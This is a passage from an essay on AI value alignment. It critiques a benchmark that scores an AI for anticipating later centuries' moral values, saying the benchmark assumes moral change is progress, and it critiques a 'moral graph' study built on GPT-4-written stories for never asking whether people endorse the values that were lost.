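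A more basic problem is the assumption that past change was progress. Predict and Coevolve give more credit for resembling later centuries, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. With three centuries, for instance, the scoring rule adds up the AI's best match among all three, its best match among the last two, and its match with the third. An AI that matched only the third century would score 3, while one that matched only the first would score 1. If a society became crueller, an AI would therefore score higher for anticipating the cruelty.

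### Asking those who lost something

Neither experiment could show that its outcome was right, since most participants can be mistaken about which of two values is wiser, and people in one century can be wrong about the century before. Someone who thinks moral facts depend on people's attitudes might take the participants' agreement as more than evidence, but she would still have to explain why a short story written by GPT-4 was a good way to bring out those attitudes.

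Neither experiment could show whether people would endorse losing what was left behind. In the moral graph study, participants judged stories GPT-4 had made up about other people's values changing. They didn't learn to live by the new value, as Callard's music student does, and then look back. Researchers could partly fix this by returning to the same people a year later. They could ask the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card whether the value that won in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", keeps what she cared about. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with her faith and her own conscience, and she might reply that this omits the child.

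Nobody can ask people from the thirteenth century whether they would accept the values of the twenty-first. Researchers could ask a model instead, but they would first need one that could answer as a medieval person would.
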